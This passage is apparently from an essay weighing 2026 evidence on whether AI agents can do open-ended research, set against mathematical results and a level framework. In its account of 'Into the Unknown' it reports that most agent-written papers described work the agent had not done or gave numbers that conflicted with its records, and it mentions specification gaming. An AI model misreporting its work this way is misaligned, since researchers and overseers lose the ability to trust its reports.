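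The two papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and neither scored higher on any other criterion, so originality wasn't the main weakness. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original authors but dropped them after trials on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the team, report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their co-authors disagree over whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first approach. The second explanation fits the early proposals better.

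Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it, failed in nearly all the same ways.

A larger test produced a similar result. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and stated in advance what a successful paper would have to do. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, taking about 14 hours each on average. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records.

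The pass mark is strict, since a paper with a 95% chance of passing each of 30 independent checks would pass all of them only 21% of the time. The integrity failures are harder to excuse, because the agents had the rules from the start.

### The AI Scientist and machine research ideas

Sakana's AI Scientist, described in a 2026 article in *Nature*, chooses its own topics within machine learning, proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Kirgis and colleagues recount that three papers by its second version went to a workshop at a major conference in 2025, where the reviewers didn't know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

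This shows that a system can go from an idea to a passable paper, but one acceptance is weak evidence of good research. When the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The ideas themselves also tend to be alike. Cao and Yang cite recent analyses in which machine-generated research ideas were narrower than people's and mostly combined several existing ones. Combining ideas is not a fault in itself, and the Euler proof does a lot of it. Narrowness matters more for open-endedness than combining does, because a system that keeps making the same kind of combination will eventually stop surprising people.

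### A loop with a real laboratory

Computer experiments leave out one source of correction, which is a physical world that doesn't behave as the system expected. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, want research systems to make more use of it. They describe an ordinary AI task as

$$Q=(P,R,G,T,V)$$

where people supply the problem $P$, its representation $R$, the goal $G$, the tools $T$ and the evaluator $V$. A discovery foundation model would be able to revise the problem, the representation and the evaluator during an investigation. It would find questions, make them testable, build concepts, propose explanations, choose experiments, revise its beliefs and improve at all of this from one project to the next.

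One working example, GALILEO, designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. Software proposes a biological target and a peptide, robots make the peptide, and instruments measure its effect on cells. People check important results with separate hands-on tests. The system then uses the measurements to revise which targets it prioritises, how it explains the effects and what it designs next.

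After five rounds, the loop had produced a reusable design rule about balancing the water-attracting and water-repelling parts of a peptide. The rule belongs at level 2 because it is a modest example of a concept that outlasts the experiment behind it. People built the laboratory, chose the overall medical aim and decided what the instruments could measure, but they did not control the results. Yang and colleagues are careful not to present GALILEO as proof that their general-purpose system works.

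### Whether a checker explains the difference

The simplest explanation for the uneven results is that mathematics has a reliable checker and open research doesn't. Good evidence from outside mathematics also supports this. Anthropic found that the best method from its AI agents beat ideas from experienced researchers on safety problems with a benchmark score. That method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

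Having a score to improve wasn't enough in Epoch AI's test. The score was noisy and each attempt required a costly training run, so the models couldn't try thousands of ideas or trust a small gain. Some tasks in *Into the Unknown* also had a clear number to improve, and no agent met the full standard on those either. A checker helps most when it takes few resources to run and gives the same result each time.

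A proof checker such as Lean can confirm each lemma of an unfinished proof, but not that the lemmas will eventually lead to the theorem, so the Navier–Stokes agents and the people directing them had to judge which partial results were worth pursuing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents received fairly accurate criticism and still didn't change course, so better evaluation alone might not have been enough to fix their papers.

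The timing also doesn't fit this explanation. Mathematicians had proof checkers for decades before 2026, and FunSearch had an exact score in 2023, but its discoveries were much smaller. Checkers alone can't explain the improvement.

### Whether the gap is closing

The other reading is that stronger models will advance open research as they have already advanced mathematics. In *Into the Unknown*, only three of the nine agents passed the integrity check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. This looks like progress, but Astra also graded the papers, including its own.

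The kind of contribution is changing as well. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes how an AI system improved a program for graphics processors by more than 15% early in 2026. Experts considered its strategy similar to the best human one but better executed. Later in the year, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared models on training an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training, while Fable introduced new techniques. Because this task is scored automatically, it is better evidence of invention than of judgement on open questions.

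Evidence from everyday research work is encouraging but hard to compare. In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over several of his tasks to AI, and it failed them all. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the best models met 65% of the requirements on a different set of tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also finds rapid progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

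Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November, five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required agents to develop their own experiments and metrics. On the *Into the Unknown* tasks, even the best agent scored zero for fully successful papers.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence fits a mixture of both. More capable models made the mathematical results possible, and reliable checkers let developers use huge amounts of computing on them without being misled. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the mathematical results came from unreleased models, and the Navier–Stokes search used thousands of agents, while the studies of open research used public models with much smaller budgets. A fair test would run the same model with the same budget on a formal problem and an open one, then repeat both runs with each new model.

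### Whether the top level is empty

Asking who supplied what gives a fairly consistent answer across the cases.

| Case | Problem | Concepts | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | People | People, apart from ideas in the evolved programs | A scoring program that people wrote |
| Navier–Stokes proof of September | People | Earlier mathematics and a new construction | Lean |
| Exotic spheres | People | An existing definition, with new examples | Lean |
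| Fourier transform | People | Existing circuits, with a new algorithm | Lean |
| Epoch AI's test | People | Mostly earlier methods | A benchmark score |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | The agents' own proposals | The original authors |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within machine learning | Mostly combinations of existing ideas | Automatic and human reviewers |
| GALILEO | People set the aim, and the system proposes targets | Existing biology and a new design rule | Laboratory measurements |

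None of these systems did all three of the following: set its own problem, invent lasting concepts and revise the standards for judging them. So Cao and Yang's verdict on level 3 still holds for any single system, even after the autumn's results. But level 3 needs revising in at least three ways.

First, the ladder combines abilities that can develop separately. The Red Queen Gödel Machine revises its evaluators, which is more than level 2 allows, but it has to take the labels that anchor them as given. Cao and Yang's own map, which has separate axes for concepts and evaluators, describes such a system better than a single ladder does.

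Level 1 also looks too low for theorem provers. Lean lets users write new definitions, so an agent can add concepts to a proof while the checker and the rules of logic stay fixed. An agent that saves those definitions and reuses them in later proofs is doing what put DreamCoder at level 2.

The last problem is that few human researchers would reach level 3 on a single project. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture, but Henri Poincaré had posed the problem, Richard Hamilton had developed a tool he used, and other mathematicians shared his standards of proof. Scientists revise their problems, concepts and standards as a community over many years. If the whole community counts as the system, it has been at level 3 for centuries, and AI now does part of the work at that level.

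A fairer test for AI would track how its concepts are used after publication. If later researchers or agents used a definition from one of these proofs to answer questions nobody had asked when the model wrote it, that would be good evidence of lasting conceptual change. To reach the top level without people, agents would also have to choose those questions and decide that the definition was worth keeping.
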